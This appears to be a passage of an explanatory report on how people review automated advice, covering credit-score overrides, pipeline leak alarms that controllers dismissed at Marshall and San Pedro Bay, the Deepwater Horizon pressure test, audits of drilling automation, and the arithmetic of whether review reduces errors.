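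A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the score counted as a decision because of the German court's finding about how banks behaved, so the ruling does not make every credit score an automated decision. A bank that refused 98 of every 100 applicants with a poor score would probably be close to the situation in the case. The answer is much less clear for a bank that refused 70, and the judgment does not give a percentage.

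Under the court's test, no one has to show that loan officers merely copied the score. Even if they did not, the score still determines whether an applicant gets the loan, and the applicant needs to know how the company calculated it to find a mistake.

A bank could try to avoid the rule by letting its officers depart from the score more often, but a case from Massachusetts suggests that this does not necessarily lead to better decisions.

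### Earnest's underwriters

Earnest is an American company that makes and refinances student loans. In July 2025 it agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle allegations about its lending, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025). Earnest denies the allegations, and no court has tested them. The office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, the text of the settlement, gives the details.

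Earnest used models to score each applicant and recommend whether to lend and at what interest rate. Written policy required a senior credit officer or a committee to approve any exception. In practice, until 2018, the underwriters who reviewed applications could override both recommendations. They had a five-page list of factors to consider, but no instructions on how to weigh them and no set way to record an exception. Some applicants in similar financial circumstances got different results.

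Until September 2017, the model's score for refinanced loans included the average default rate at the applicant's former college. A graduate who had always paid on time could therefore lose points because others from the same college had defaulted. The Attorney General alleges that Black and Hispanic applicants were more likely than white applicants to be penalised in this way. The college default rate may still have helped to predict defaults on average, even if it had this effect.

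Staff chose this early model's variables and set their weights, rather than having the model learn them from data. The Attorney General alleges that Earnest designed a later model, for new student loans, at least partly to reproduce the earlier decisions on refinanced loans. If so, the later model would have applied the underwriters' biases more consistently and to more people, even with their discretion removed.

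The company also had trouble explaining its refusals, although American law requires lenders to give specific reasons. Employees chose the reasons from a menu that sometimes left out the educational factors in the model. If the real reason was missing, they picked another. Later, a model generated the reasons automatically. When it failed to produce one, an employee who could not see how the scoring model had reached its result largely had to guess why the applicant had been refused.

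### When does an override add information?

Overriding a credit score is most likely to help when the loan officer knows something relevant that the score leaves out. For example, an applicant may have just signed a contract for a better job, or a missed payment on their record may be the bank's own error. But officers can also mistake their reaction to an accent or a familiar college for useful information.

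*Managers versus Machines* (2022) examines commercial lending, where a loan manager can adjust a scorecard's risk rating before the bank decides. The researchers aimed to reproduce these adjustments with machine learning. If a model succeeded, that would show that the adjustments followed a pattern in the available data, which the bank could perhaps apply without a manager. If it failed, the managers might have used private information or been inconsistent. Neither result would show whether the adjustments were good, because that depends on which borrowers repay.

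A bank could test this with its own loans. Suppose it lends only to people with a default risk of 5% or less, and its score puts 1,000 applicants at 8%. Officers approve 200 of them anyway. If the officers have no useful information, about 16 of the 200 should default. If only six default, the rate is 3%, and the officers have probably found safer borrowers whose risk the score overstated. The test needs a fair number of loans, because with 20 approvals the difference would be about one default, which could easily be chance.

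The opposite kind of override, in which an officer refuses an applicant whose credit score qualifies them for a loan, is harder to test because the bank cannot see whether the applicant would have repaid. The bank could find out by lending to a random sample of these applicants, but it would then be making loans that its own staff considered bad.

Good repayment figures do not rule out bias either. Earnest's underwriters could offer better terms to someone with a job at a top law firm, on the theory that such jobs lead to high incomes. Those borrowers may well have repaid reliably. The figures would not show whether the underwriters had overlooked nurses or electricians who were just as reliable. To check for that, a bank has to compare how often its officers make exceptions for different groups of applicants with the same score and similar finances. (A later section covers a laboratory study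 for the EU of how people respond to biased recommendations.)

If a job title predicts repayment, the bank can add it to the model, where staff can test its effect on different groups. An officer's discretion is easier to justify for facts too rare or recent for a model to have learned from. Even then, the officer should write down the fact so that someone else can check it.

The settlement requires Earnest to keep many of the records that such tests need. For each application, it must record the model's prediction, how staff used it, the decision and price, and whether the borrower later fell behind. These records will let the company compare its exceptions with its other loans, but they cannot show how the people it refused would have repaid. Earnest must also test its models every year for unfair effects.

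## Why did pipeline controllers discount correct leak alarms?

Pipeline controllers, like the bank analysts in the previous section, see many false alarms. But the alarms were correct in two American oil spills, at Marshall, Michigan, in 2010 and in San Pedro Bay, California, in 2021. The controllers discounted the alarms and restarted the pumps, twice at Marshall and seven times in San Pedro Bay. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents, reconstructed both events from control-system data and interviews.

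### How the software detects a leak

The leak alarm in the first section compared the amount of oil entering a pipe with the amount leaving it. Enbridge, the Canadian company that owned the Marshall pipeline, used a more elaborate version. Engineers gave the software the pipe's length, diameter, valves, pump stations and elevations. The software combined these with live readings of pressure, flow, temperature and density to calculate the expected flow and pressure in each section of pipe, and it raised an alarm when the measured flow differed too much. It relied on a physical model and did not learn from data.

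Enbridge's alarms covered periods of 5 minutes, 20 minutes or 2 hours. A large leak produces a clear imbalance within 5 minutes, but a smaller one has to continue for longer before the missing oil exceeds the meters' normal error.

A pump start or a shutdown can look like a leak because a change in flow takes time to travel along the pipe.

Pockets of vapour cause a similar problem. Where the pressure falls low enough, some of the oil turns to vapour, which controllers call column separation. While oil is refilling the pocket, more goes into the pipe than comes out, as in a leak. Enbridge's model assumed a pipe full of liquid, so it was unreliable when a pocket was present. But a rupture also lowers the pressure and leaves a pocket, which the software also indicates as column separation, so evidence of a pocket does not rule out a leak.

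Small leaks can stay below the threshold. *Pipeline Leak Detection*, a conference report from Alaska's Department of Environmental Conservation, treats detecting a leak of 1% of daily flow as the bare minimum. The Marshall pipeline carried about 11.9 million gallons a day, so a system that only just met this standard could miss a leak of nearly 119,000 gallons (450 cubic metres) a day. The consultancy Accufacts told the US pipeline regulator that physics limits how quickly a remote computer system can detect even a rupture.

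### Seventeen hours at Marshall

At 17:58 on 25 July 2010, Enbridge's Line 6B burst in a wetland near Marshall while controllers in Edmonton, Alberta, were completing a planned ten-hour shutdown of the pipeline. Three alarms about pressure and the local pump station appeared almost at once, according to the NTSB's *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012). By 18:03 the controller also had a 5-minute leak alarm, the type that indicates the largest leaks. At 18:05 the analyst responsible for the leak detection software told him that the cause was column separation.

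Within minutes the leak alarm cleared and the controllers stopped worrying, even though the pressure at Marshall stayed at zero. Leak alarms cleared whenever a line shut down, because the oil stopped flowing. The head of the analysts' group said this was common knowledge, but it was in neither the analysts' procedures nor the control room's.

A new shift took over at about 20:00. Enbridge required staff to pass on certain information but did not require them to write it down. The new controller and one of the new shift leads later said that nobody had told them about the alarms. The controller did know that an upstream pump station was closed for an inspection, so he expected low pressure and a difficult start.

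He started the line at 04:04, and a leak alarm appeared at 04:12. The analyst now on duty also blamed column separation. He then realised that the software did not have the right settings for the closed station, which gave him another reason to doubt its alarms.

Enbridge's procedures required staff to stop a line if they could not resolve a column separation, or finish analysing a leak alarm, within 10 minutes. The company had adopted this limit after a 1991 rupture in Minnesota, when staff in the same control room blamed column separation and faulty instruments and kept pumping for more than an hour. During the Marshall rupture, a shift lead instead used a draft procedure that allowed extra time to refill a line known to have drained. He estimated that refilling would take 20 minutes, but the line ran for about an hour, with almost no pressure beyond Marshall, before he ordered a stop.

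That hour was a fair test of the column-separation theory, and the results contradicted it. The controller reported pumping in about 396,000 gallons an hour, but the terminal at the far end had received only 71,062 gallons since pumping began. Even if the average rate had been half the reported one, almost two-thirds of the oil would have been missing. Under another Enbridge procedure, staff were supposed to treat a difference of more than 10% as a confirmed leak.

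Several people thought the line might be leaking. The controller told a colleague that either the line had drained or he had a leak. The operator of the receiving terminal said that he had also raised the possibility of a leak, but that the analyst dismissed it. At 06:35 a shift lead phoned the on-call supervisor, who saw two options. They could call it a leak, or call it column separation and try again. The analyst told them that the alarm was "false", and the supervisor chose to try again. The second start lasted from 07:20 to 07:52 and was no more successful than the first.

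Later that morning, a controller from the next shift found the previous evening's sudden drop in the pressure data. At 10:16 a shift lead asked a regional manager whether to send someone to walk along the pipe. The manager thought it unnecessary, partly because nobody had phoned to report a leak, and said he was comfortable with another start. Staff were preparing a third restart when they learned of the spill, according to Inside Climate News' *Enbridge Restarted Ruptured Oil Pipeline —Twice*. At 11:17 a gas company worker called to report oil running into a creek, and a minute later the controllers closed the valves on either side of the rupture.

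About 843,444 gallons (3,200 cubic metres) had escaped, and the NTSB attributed 81% of it to the two restarts. About 320 people reported symptoms consistent with exposure to crude oil, and the clean-up had cost more than $767 million by the time of the NTSB's report.

### How doubt about the software became permission to pump

The analyst was right that the software was unreliable when there was vapour in the line. But an alarm from an unreliable system might still be correct, so someone needed to check for a leak another way. Enbridge's instructions told analysts to report that the software was unreliable and let the controller decide whether to start the line.

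Control-room staff expected the analyst to call an alarm "valid" or "false", terms that did not appear in the analysts' instructions. Staff needed a manager's approval to start the line after a "valid" alarm, but not after a "false" one. The analyst's doubts about the software therefore made it easier to restart the pumps.

The controller had the authority to stop the line, and company policy protected him from punishment for doing so. In practice, the NTSB found, the analyst led the team, and even the supervisor deferred to the analyst. This was understandable, since the analyst on duty overnight had spent 20 years as a controller. He knew the software's weaknesses, but he went beyond explaining them and proposed a cause and a remedy, which nobody else tested.

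Column separation was also a common explanation, accounting for three of every five calls in a typical shift, according to the same analyst. But on Line 6B, staff had attributed only three leak alarms to it in the previous year, none of them near Marshall, where the land is fairly flat. The controllers did not first check the elevation profile or the alarm history, from which they could have learned that column separation was unlikely there.

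Local people had better evidence of a leak than the control room did. From 21:25 on the first evening, they called the emergency services about a strong smell of gas or oil. Firefighters searched with gas detectors and found nothing, and dispatchers told later callers that a crew had already investigated. The emergency services did not contact Enbridge, and the control room did not contact anyone in Marshall. The NTSB concluded that control room staff took the lack of phone calls as evidence that there was no leak. That inference would have been reasonable only if residents were likely to recognise the smell of crude oil and know whom to call.

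Enbridge's controllers practised for leaks every year, but their simulators had no alarms from the leak detection software. They also trained separately from the analysts and supervisors. The NTSB recommended that the whole team practise together twice a year, using both the control system and the leak detection software.

Following the rules more closely would have helped at two points. On the first evening, the combination of alarms required an immediate shutdown and an emergency call to field staff. The line was already shutting down, so only the call would have helped, by sending someone to look for oil. In the morning, stopping after 10 minutes would have limited the amount pumped. Without any restart, the spill would have been roughly 160,000 gallons on the NTSB's figures, which would still have been a serious accident but less than a fifth of the actual size.

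### Eight alarms in San Pedro Bay

A 17-mile pipeline carried oil along the seabed of San Pedro Bay from platform Elly to a pump station in Long Beach. Ships' anchors damaged it in January 2021, and a crack slowly grew until the pipe began to leak that October. The NTSB's *Anchor Strike of Underwater Pipeline and Eventual Crude Oil Release* (2024) gives the times in the table.

| Alarm | Pump restarted | Alarm sounded | Pump stopped | What the staff did next |
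|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Already running | 16:10 | About 17:10 | Let the line settle |
| 2 | About 17:40 | About 17:52 | About 17:53 | Looked for a leak on the platform |
| 3 | 19:03 | About 19:15 | 19:42 | Rebooted the leak detection system |
| 4 | About 20:29 | About 20:39 | 20:43 | Switched to another flow meter |
| 5 | About 21:12 | 21:23 | 21:24 | Found no fault in the platform's meters or valves |
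| 6 | About 21:44 | 22:01 | 22:33 | Left the pump off for 42 minutes |
| 7 | 23:15 | 23:30 | About 02:20 | Sent a boat to look for oil in the dark |
| 8 | 05:11 | 05:28 | 06:04 | Sent the boat again in daylight |

An alarm sounded within 10 to 17 minutes of every restart. The crew treated each restart as a test of whether the system had returned to normal, but a leak would have produced the same pattern as a faulty meter or a software error, so restarting could not identify the cause. Each restart also pumped more oil into the leaking pipe.

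The controllers had several reasons to suspect a false alarm. Earlier that day, a tank that separates water from the oil had malfunctioned, and the mixture in the pipeline was about 50% water instead of the usual 0.5%. The crew fixed the tank at about 16:00, minutes before the first leak alarm, and attributed many of the odd readings to the water.

The control room had also been losing contact with the onshore pump station, a frequent problem. The day controller told investigators that he thought the first leak alarm was another effect of this problem. The NTSB compared the records and found no correlation between the lost connections and the leak alarms.

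The leak detection system itself gave the most misleading information by placing the leak at "Mile 0", on the platform, when the crack was under water almost five miles off the coast. Staff inspected the platform and the water around it, found no oil, and became more confident that the alarms were false.

The system estimated the location from just two pressure meters, one at each end of the line. According to the company's own spill plan, it could place a leak of more than 20% of the flow to within about 5% of the distance between the meters, or nearly a mile on this pipeline. For smaller leaks the error grew rapidly. The screen displayed a single location, however, and the controllers had no formal training to help them fully understand the system. They had disproved the location and took this as evidence against the leak. (The NTSB describes a volume comparison, a pattern-recognition test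 and a proprietary method for locating leaks, which leaves open whether any part of the system learned from data.)

During the seventh alarm, the staff spent two hours comparing meter readings from the two ends of the pipeline by hand and found that 16 to 20 barrels an hour were going missing. They stopped the pump and called for a boat. Its crew searched in the dark with a spotlight and flashlights and saw no oil. One minute after they reported this, the controller restarted the pump. The search outweighed the meter readings, even though failing to see oil on open water at night was weak evidence that there was no leak.

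A ship's crew noticed an oil slick at 18:13 and reported it to the Coast Guard, and a satellite picture taken at 18:58 also showed a sign of the spill. The pipeline company received neither report because nobody yet knew where the oil came from. The company's boat found the slick at 08:09 the next morning.

Beta Offshore, which ran the pipeline, had a written procedure that told controllers in bold red letters to shut down the pipeline if they suspected a leak or the system indicated one, and then to close valves to isolate it. The controllers stopped the pump eight times but did not isolate the pipeline until after the boat had found the oil. About 588 barrels (93 cubic metres) leaked, compared with an estimated 34 barrels by five minutes after the first alarm. The spill caused about $160 million in damage, including clean-up costs.

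The day controller had slept only about two hours before his shift. The NTSB thought fatigue had probably affected him but blamed the mistaken response on inadequate training, partly because the night controller agreed with his decisions. Beta Offshore could not provide records of practising an emergency shutdown of this line in the previous five years. After the spill, it installed better radio links, agreed to train staff with simulations, and planned to add a third controller to the platform.

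The NTSB has since linked both spills to another accident in which uncertainty about control-system data delayed a shutdown.

### How often do control rooms notice a leak first?

The Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA), the US pipeline regulator, commissioned *Leak Detection Study* (Shaw, Phillips and colleagues, 2012), which examined incidents from January 2010 to July 2012, including how companies first learned of them. That period included the Marshall spill. According to SEJ's *Study Finds Flaws in Pipeline Leak Detection Systems* (2012), which quotes a New York Times report, control rooms identified 17% of leaks from lines carrying oil and other hazardous liquids, 16% from long-distance gas pipelines, and less than 1% from the local gas pipes that supply homes and businesses. Members of the public were more likely to notice a spill than the companies' own systems.

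Some pipelines had no leak detection software, and some leaks may have been too small for it to detect, so these numbers do not mean that the software missed 83% of the leaks from liquid pipelines. Atmos International (2014), which sells leak detection systems, claimed that the vast majority of the incidents involved lines with only basic systems or none, but that many of the more advanced systems had also failed to detect leaks.

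The control room can also fail when the software works. At Marshall, the software raised an alarm within five minutes of the rupture, but Enbridge learned of the leak from an outsider. To learn what needs fixing, a regulator would have to count leaks that raised no alarm separately from leaks whose alarms staff dismissed. In a related complaint, two industry groups said the draft study would have been more useful if it had addressed common weaknesses in staff, procedures and technology (API/AOPL, 2012).

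The study is best read as history, since US rules on control rooms were only beginning to take effect at the time.

### The control-room rule

PHMSA issued those rules in December 2009, less than eight months before the Marshall spill. PHMSA's *Pipeline Safety* (2009) requires companies to define controllers' responsibilities, give them the information and training they need, prevent fatigue and manage alarms. Companies must also consider the control room when they change equipment on the line. PHMSA's later summary, *Control Room Management Remaining Items of Concern*, also lists learning from operating experience.

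Most of these requirements did not yet apply to Enbridge in July 2010. PHMSA later required companies to have procedures for shift changes and fatigue training in place by 1 October 2011, 16 months earlier than first planned, according to its *Pipeline Safety*. Inspectors began checking companies' plans in August 2011 (PHMSA, 2018).

The rule addresses several of the weaknesses at Marshall. With a proper handover, the night shift might have known about the evening's alarms. Better coordination of changes might have ensured that the software had the right settings before the restart. The rule also requires enough time off between shifts for eight hours of continuous sleep, which the day controller in San Pedro Bay did not get.

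On alarms, Beta Offshore's procedures under the rule required staff to identify and analyse false alarms every month. Such reviews can reveal a faulty sensor or a badly chosen threshold before staff stop believing the system. They depend on someone finding out whether each alarm really was false, however. If a company simply records the controller's explanation, it will count a dismissed leak as one more false alarm. (A later section covers standards for managing alarms.)

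Ten years after the rule's first deadlines, controllers still responded poorly in San Pedro Bay. PHMSA alleged that Beta Offshore had not adequately trained its controllers to understand the pipeline and respond safely to abnormal conditions. The company had a clear written instruction to stop, but its staff had little practice following it when the alarm seemed to have a harmless cause.

### Would machine learning reduce the false alarms?

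A model trained on past data might distinguish a normal pump start from a leak better than a fixed threshold does. If so, controllers would see fewer false alarms and have more reason to trust the alarms that remained. Neither spill provides a false-alarm rate for such a model, and a supplier's figure would need independent testing.

Ruptures are so rare that a company has few examples to train a model on. Developers can simulate leaks or draw oil off the line on purpose, but a simulation may leave out the problems that confused the controllers, such as a pipe half full of water. Training on past records carries the same risk as training on bank analysts' past decisions, since a model could learn to ignore leaks that staff had mislabelled as column separation.

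A useful test would have someone other than the supplier draw off known amounts of oil without warning the control room, including during starts and shutdowns. The tester would report how many of these leaks the system detected, how quickly it detected them, and how many false alarms it raised over several months of normal operation. The test would need a fair number of trials, because a system that misses one leak in five has about an 11% chance of detecting all of the leaks in a ten-leak test.

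## What is known about computer advice in drilling and plant control?

A drilling crew that suspects trouble in its well can quickly check by stopping the pumps and seeing whether fluid keeps coming out. If it does, oil, gas or water is probably entering the well from the rock, which drillers call a kick. The pipeline controllers in the previous section had no such quick check.

A gas kick is especially dangerous because gas expands as it rises. The expanding gas pushes drilling fluid (mud) out of the well, which lowers the pressure on the gas and lets it expand even faster. At the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico, where the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in 2010, a barrel of gas could expand more than a hundredfold as it rose the 5,000 feet from the seabed to the rig, according to the National Commission that investigated the disaster.

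### What a driller can check

Kick detection software uses the same signs as the crew. The most reliable sign is the volume of mud in the rig's tanks. Mud that goes down the well should come back up, so a growing volume suggests that something else is coming up with it. Other software recommends settings such as the load on the drill bit, or predicts equipment failures from measurements such as temperature and vibration.

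| Advice | What the crew can compare it with | What is hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid is entering the well | Tank volume, flow in against flow out, a look at the well with the pumps off | A small influx while mud is moving between tanks |
| Put more load on the bit | Drilling speed and vibration after the change | Whether another setting would have worked better |
| A part will soon fail | An inspection or a second sensor | Whether a part replaced early would really have failed |

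The blowout preventer, a stack of valves that can seal the well in an emergency, often sits on the seabed, so inspecting it can be expensive. Bringing it up and putting it back can take several days, according to the National Academies' *Application of Remote Real-Time Monitoring to Offshore Oil and Gas Operations*, a 2016 study for the US offshore regulator. A crew therefore cannot easily check a warning that a valve may be failing. The study also reports that maintenance records for blowout preventers may be incomplete, which makes it harder to build a good predictive model.

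Only some of these advisory systems learn from data. Lootz, Bergh and Heide (2025), who work for Norway's offshore safety regulator, Havtil, report that most AI in the Norwegian industry supports decisions by operators or engineers. Their examples include spotting corrosion in images and planning maintenance. Some systems, such as automated drilling, have begun to control parts of the work directly under human supervision.

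### The pressure test at Macondo

The Deepwater Horizon's crew relied mainly on people watching data displays, so the case shows what can go wrong without a computer adviser. On 20 April 2010 the crew was preparing to leave the well sealed for later use. To check the seal, they replaced some of the heavy mud with lighter seawater, released the pressure in the drill pipe and closed the pipe. If the well had been sealed, the pressure would have stayed at zero.

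The first clue came before the test itself. The drill pipe contained only seawater, while the space around it also held mud and a dense fluid called spacer, which separates mud from seawater. The heavier side pushed up on the lighter one, and an engineer could calculate the resulting pressure in advance. In pounds per square inch (psi), the figures in the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) give

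mud 2,766 + spacer 1,044 − seawater 2,223 = 1,587

or about 1,600 psi. The gauge showed 2,300. The rig's pumps were about 90% efficient, not 96.1% as the procedure assumed, so they had moved too little seawater and left some spacer too low in the well. The investigators thought that the well was probably leaking by then too. Nobody had given the crew the expected figure, so they had no particular reason to find 2,300 suspicious.

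During the test the crew released the pressure three times, and each time it came back, finally reaching 1,400 psi. A supervisor reportedly attributed this to a "bladder effect", in which heavy mud pressed on a rubber seal in the blowout preventer and passed that pressure to the drill pipe. The National Commission concluded that only a leak into the well could have caused the reading.

A representative of BP, which operated the well, then had the crew repeat the test on the kill line, another pipe between the blowout preventer and the rig. Nothing flowed from it for 30 minutes. The two pipes led to the same place and should have had the same pressure, but the drill pipe stayed at 1,400 psi. Spacer may have plugged the kill line. At 8 p.m., BP's representatives, in consultation with the crew, declared the test a success.

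The U.S. Chemical Safety Board attributes this to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and use evidence that supports what one already believes. The well had passed a different pressure test that day, the supervisor was highly respected, and one of BP's representatives recalled about 50 earlier tests of this kind without a failure. The explanation is plausible but partly inferred, because some of the people who made the decision died that night.

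### Forty minutes of rising pressure

The crew then replaced the remaining mud with seawater, which removed the weight holding back the oil and gas. The National Commission reconstructed what followed.

| Time (p.m.) | Pumps | Pressure in the drill pipe | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:01 to 9:08 | Steady | Rose from 1,250 to 1,350 psi | Apparently did not notice |
| 9:08 to 9:14 | Off | Rose by about 250 psi | Tested the returning fluid for oil, then restarted the pumps |
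| From about 9:30 | Off | Fell, then rose by 550 psi in 5.5 minutes | Discussed the difference between the two pipes |
| About 9:36 | Off | Fell when released, then climbed again | Did not check for flow or close the well |
| 9:40 to 9:43 | Off | Falling since 9:39 | Began closing the well as mud spilled onto the rig floor |

The first explosion came at about 9:49, and 11 people died. The data that the drillers normally used sank with the rig. The table uses data from a second system, so it only approximates what the crew had on their screens.

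### What would automated advice have changed?

A simple alarm that sounds if the pressure rises while the pumps are off could have alerted the crew between 9:08 and 9:14, about half an hour before mud reached the rig floor. It needs no machine learning. By the time the crew acted, gas had already passed the blowout preventer and the flow may have been too strong for its valves. The Commission thought an earlier response would have improved the odds of sealing the well. The Commission saw "no apparent reason" why displays could not include more sophisticated alarms, according to Computerworld's *Official report*.

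The crew might still have dismissed the alarm. A technician who looked for flow while the pumps were off said he saw none, which would have been a good reason to call the alarm false. At about 9:30 the driller noticed an odd pressure difference and stopped the pumps to investigate, but ten minutes later the well was still open. An alarm would have alerted the crew to the problem sooner, but they would have had to work out for themselves what it meant.

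An alarm during the earlier test would have added almost nothing, since everyone in the discussion knew about the 1,400 psi. A calculated value of 1,600 psi beside the gauge reading of 2,300 psi would have been more useful, and it would have appeared at about 5 p.m., before anyone had proposed the bladder effect. Even this improvement did not require a computer, since the U.S. Chemical Safety Board notes that a written procedure with the expected pressure and a maximum would also have helped.

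Software would have had trouble interpreting the tank volume, because the crew kept moving mud from one tank to another. Without a record of every transfer, the program could have mistaken a transfer for a kick, or missed a kick that a transfer had hidden. A machine-learning model trained on tests like the 50 that BP's representative remembered would have had no failed test to learn from.

### An audit of automated drilling

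Eleven years later, inspectors visited the Transocean Enabler, another rig owned by Transocean, the drilling contractor at Macondo. The rig was working for the Norwegian company Equinor. It had a system for early kick detection and automated drilling control, which carries out parts of the drilling while the driller supervises. The Petroleum Safety Authority Norway, now called Havtil, published the results in its *Report of an audit of technology development* (2021).

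The inspectors found that the rig's local procedures did not describe the kick detection system. They also found no proof that Transocean had analysed the alarms to make sure the crew could notice and respond to them in time. These were two of six breaches of the regulations.

Training was another problem. People who joined the crew after the system was installed got little practical training, for example on simulators. Temporary workers often came from agencies, and Transocean did not require them to know the system. Crew members were largely unaware of the risks of switching between automatic and manual control, although they would have to do this if the automation failed. Some also said that the threshold for taking over manually was high.

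Responsibility was unclear at several levels. The crew tracked the length of the drill string (the assembled pipe in the well) in both an old spreadsheet and a new digital tool, and people disagreed about who was responsible for the new tool. Equinor required its contractor, Transocean, to use the automation and measured how efficiently it did so, but had not checked whether Transocean's way of managing the risks worked. The software had received about 300 updates and fixes since installation, and the companies had mostly assessed each change on its own, without considering how it affected the drilling.

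The working conditions also made supervision harder. Inspectors saw 28 indicators that timed parts of the work in minutes and seconds, and crew members said the time pressure from such targets affected safe working. Some crew members stayed in the operator's chair for three to six hours, occasionally for a whole shift.

The audit covered one rig for five days and relied partly on 13 interviews, so it cannot show how common these problems were. It is also unclear from the audit whether any part of the system learned from data. Its findings are still among the best public evidence, because the inspectors were independent and could compare what managers said with documents and the crew's accounts. The inspectors praised the companies for consulting users early in the design.

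### Why crews switch the systems off

*Challenges and Opportunities of Implementing the Operators' Perspective* (Holen, Aalberg and Johnsen, 2023) reports similar complaints from interviews with 27 professionals about two Norwegian drilling automation projects. Researchers from the institute SINTEF and the Norwegian University of Science and Technology did the work for the regulator. Interviewees often complained of "too many alarms". Different suppliers had designed the screens in one cabin, each with its own logic, which made the alarms harder to understand.

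Crews sometimes left a system off when it would have worked well, because they did not understand its calculations or did not trust it. A crew that leaves such software off loses any help it could give in detecting a kick. In an earlier project, a drilling crew refused to use a pipe-handling robot, and the company sent the robot back to shore.

Problems arose when a system reached its operating limits and switched itself off. The driller then had to take over at a difficult moment, without a clear idea of what the software had been doing. Some suppliers said that robots made training unnecessary, but one provider built a full-scale facility where crews could practise taking over.

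Havtil's *Technical solutions for human monitoring and control in automated drilling operations* describes a handover method proposed by researchers at the Norwegian institute NORCE. The system moves to a temporary safe state so that the driller has time to assess the situation. The researchers illustrate the risks with three invented scenarios, one of them about a planning tool based on a language model (a later section covers such tools). The scenarios are useful for design but are not evidence of how often anything goes wrong.

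### Relying on the person in the loop

Lootz and colleagues describe developers and managers who say their AI will be safe because a person will always be there to step in. Many of them seemed unfamiliar with research showing that people are poor at monitoring a system for long periods. Those who involved users often asked them about normal operations rather than accidents.

Buyers did not always know what they were supervising, because some suppliers did not tell them about updates or which version of a model was in use. It was also sometimes unclear who would maintain the model. After an update, a system may make different mistakes from the ones a driller has learned to expect.

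These observations come from audits and meetings since 2018. The paper doesn't count how many companies had each problem, and also mentions developers who understood major accidents well. Havtil's *Weak risk management of AI in high-hazard industry* repeats the concerns but adds no separate evidence, because it is an interview based on the same paper. In 2025 the regulator reminded companies that its existing safety rules also apply to AI (Havtil's *Follow-up of artificial intelligence and safety*).

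The regulator, Havtil, also recommends in *AI on the fast track* that unsafe conditions be detected independently of the system containing the AI. On a drilling rig, that might be a simple tank-volume alarm that works whatever the learned model predicts. The alarm would need its own sensor, or one faulty reading could cause errors in both the alarm and the model.

Less is public about AI in processing plants. After Norwegian audits of control-room alarms, companies improved how they analysed working conditions there, according to Petroleum Safety Authority Norway's *Human and organisational factors*, but those audits concerned alarms in general. In Britain, Corbett (2015), in *Human Factors and automation*, a talk from the Health and Safety Executive's laboratory, raised safety concerns about automation without reviewing a particular AI system. (The next section covers control-room experiments.)

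### Could someone on shore be the second check?

Data from the Deepwater Horizon went to shore in real time, and BP staff could view them from anywhere with an internet connection. Such access gives little protection unless someone is assigned to watch the data and knows whom to call. The National Academies committee called for explicit rules on how onshore staff should raise concerns with the rig.

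Industry representatives told the committee that decisions should stay offshore. They also doubted the sensors' reliability and feared that adding more sensors would produce more unreliable data. The committee replied that a well-designed network, in which software compares readings from different sensors, could reduce that problem. It did not recommend continuous remote monitoring of every well.

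In 2016 most companies were still researching automation, so the study's technical findings are now dated. A later review, covered in World Oil's *Offshore oil and gas risk management improved, but still lacking*, found that the industry had made relatively little progress in using monitoring and automation to improve safety decisions.

### Performance claims and missing accidents

Companies describe the benefits much more confidently. Offshore Engineer's *AI & Offshore Energy* reports that the software firm eDrilling is developing a drilling agent and says it would behave like an experienced engineer, but this describes a plan rather than a test result. Companies that used remote monitoring told the National Academies committee that it improved safety and efficiency, though companies that have paid for a system are not neutral judges of it.

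Lootz and colleagues mention models that score 70%, 80% or 90% in testing. As with the bank alerts, such accuracy figures mean little for events as rare as kicks. A buyer needs to know how many kicks a detector caught, how early it caught them, and how many false alarms it raised.

As of 2025, no public investigation had attributed an oil and gas accident to a machine-learning advisory system. Lootz and colleagues write that nobody had investigated an AI incident in the industry, in Norway or abroad, and that their agency had received no reports of one. But the industry had no criteria for which AI incidents to report. If a driller followed bad advice from software and a kick resulted, the company could report a well-control incident without mentioning the software.

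Even if every accident were reported, an absence of accidents would be weak evidence of safety, because the technology is new and serious accidents are rare. A computer adviser that caused a disaster at one in every 100 wells would be far too dangerous to use, but a company that had used it on 100 wells would still have about a 37% chance of having seen no disaster.

Smaller events would provide evidence sooner. Norway already collects reports of well-control incidents and gas leaks every year, and companies could add to these reports whether software had given advice beforehand, what the advice was and whether the crew followed it.

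## Do people with machine advice decide better than either alone?

A reviewer can correct a system's mistakes, but can also replace a correct output with a wrong one. Three rates determine whether review reduces errors overall. Let e be the share of outputs that the system gets wrong, c the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects, and s the share of correct outputs that the reviewer spoils. The error rate after review is then

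e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × s

which is lower than e only if

e × c > (1 − e) × s

Suppose a system is wrong 5% of the time, and its reviewer corrects 40% of the errors and spoils 3% of the correct outputs. Of 1,000 outputs, 50 start out wrong. The reviewer fixes 20 of these but spoils about 28.5 of the other 950, so the error rate rises from 5% to 5.85%. It rises because there are 19 times as many correct outputs as wrong ones, while the reviewer is only about 13 times as likely to change a wrong output as a correct one.

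The rarer the system's errors are, the less a reviewer can afford to spoil. The table assumes a reviewer who corrects 40% of errors.

| System's error rate | Share of correct outputs at which review stops helping |
|---|---|
| 30% | 17.1% |
| 10% | 4.4% |
| 5% | 2.1% |
| 1% | 0.4% |
| 0.1% | 0.04% |

By the same arithmetic, review greatly reduces errors when most outputs are wrong, as with bank alerts. In the invented bank from the earlier section, 49,950 of 50,850 alerts were false. If analysts close 95% of the false alerts and mistakenly close 10% of the true ones, the number of errors falls from 49,950 to about 2,590, including 90 crimes that the software found and the analysts dismissed.

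An error count gives every error equal weight, though errors are rarely equally bad. Suppose the reviewer in the first example checks a list of 1,000 military targets, 50 of them wrong, and removes 20 wrong targets and about 28 legitimate ones. The review increases the number of errors, but it is still worthwhile if striking a wrong target is at least 1.5 times as bad as sparing a legitimate one. Most people would put the ratio far higher if the wrong target were a school.

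### What the averages show

The largest body of evidence comes from experiments that tested people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 such experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It reported the differences in performance between them in standard deviations, which measure how widely scores vary.

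On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than people or AI alone, whichever did better. If scores follow a bell curve, the average combination would score at about the 74th percentile of people working alone, but at the 41st percentile of the better performer's scores.

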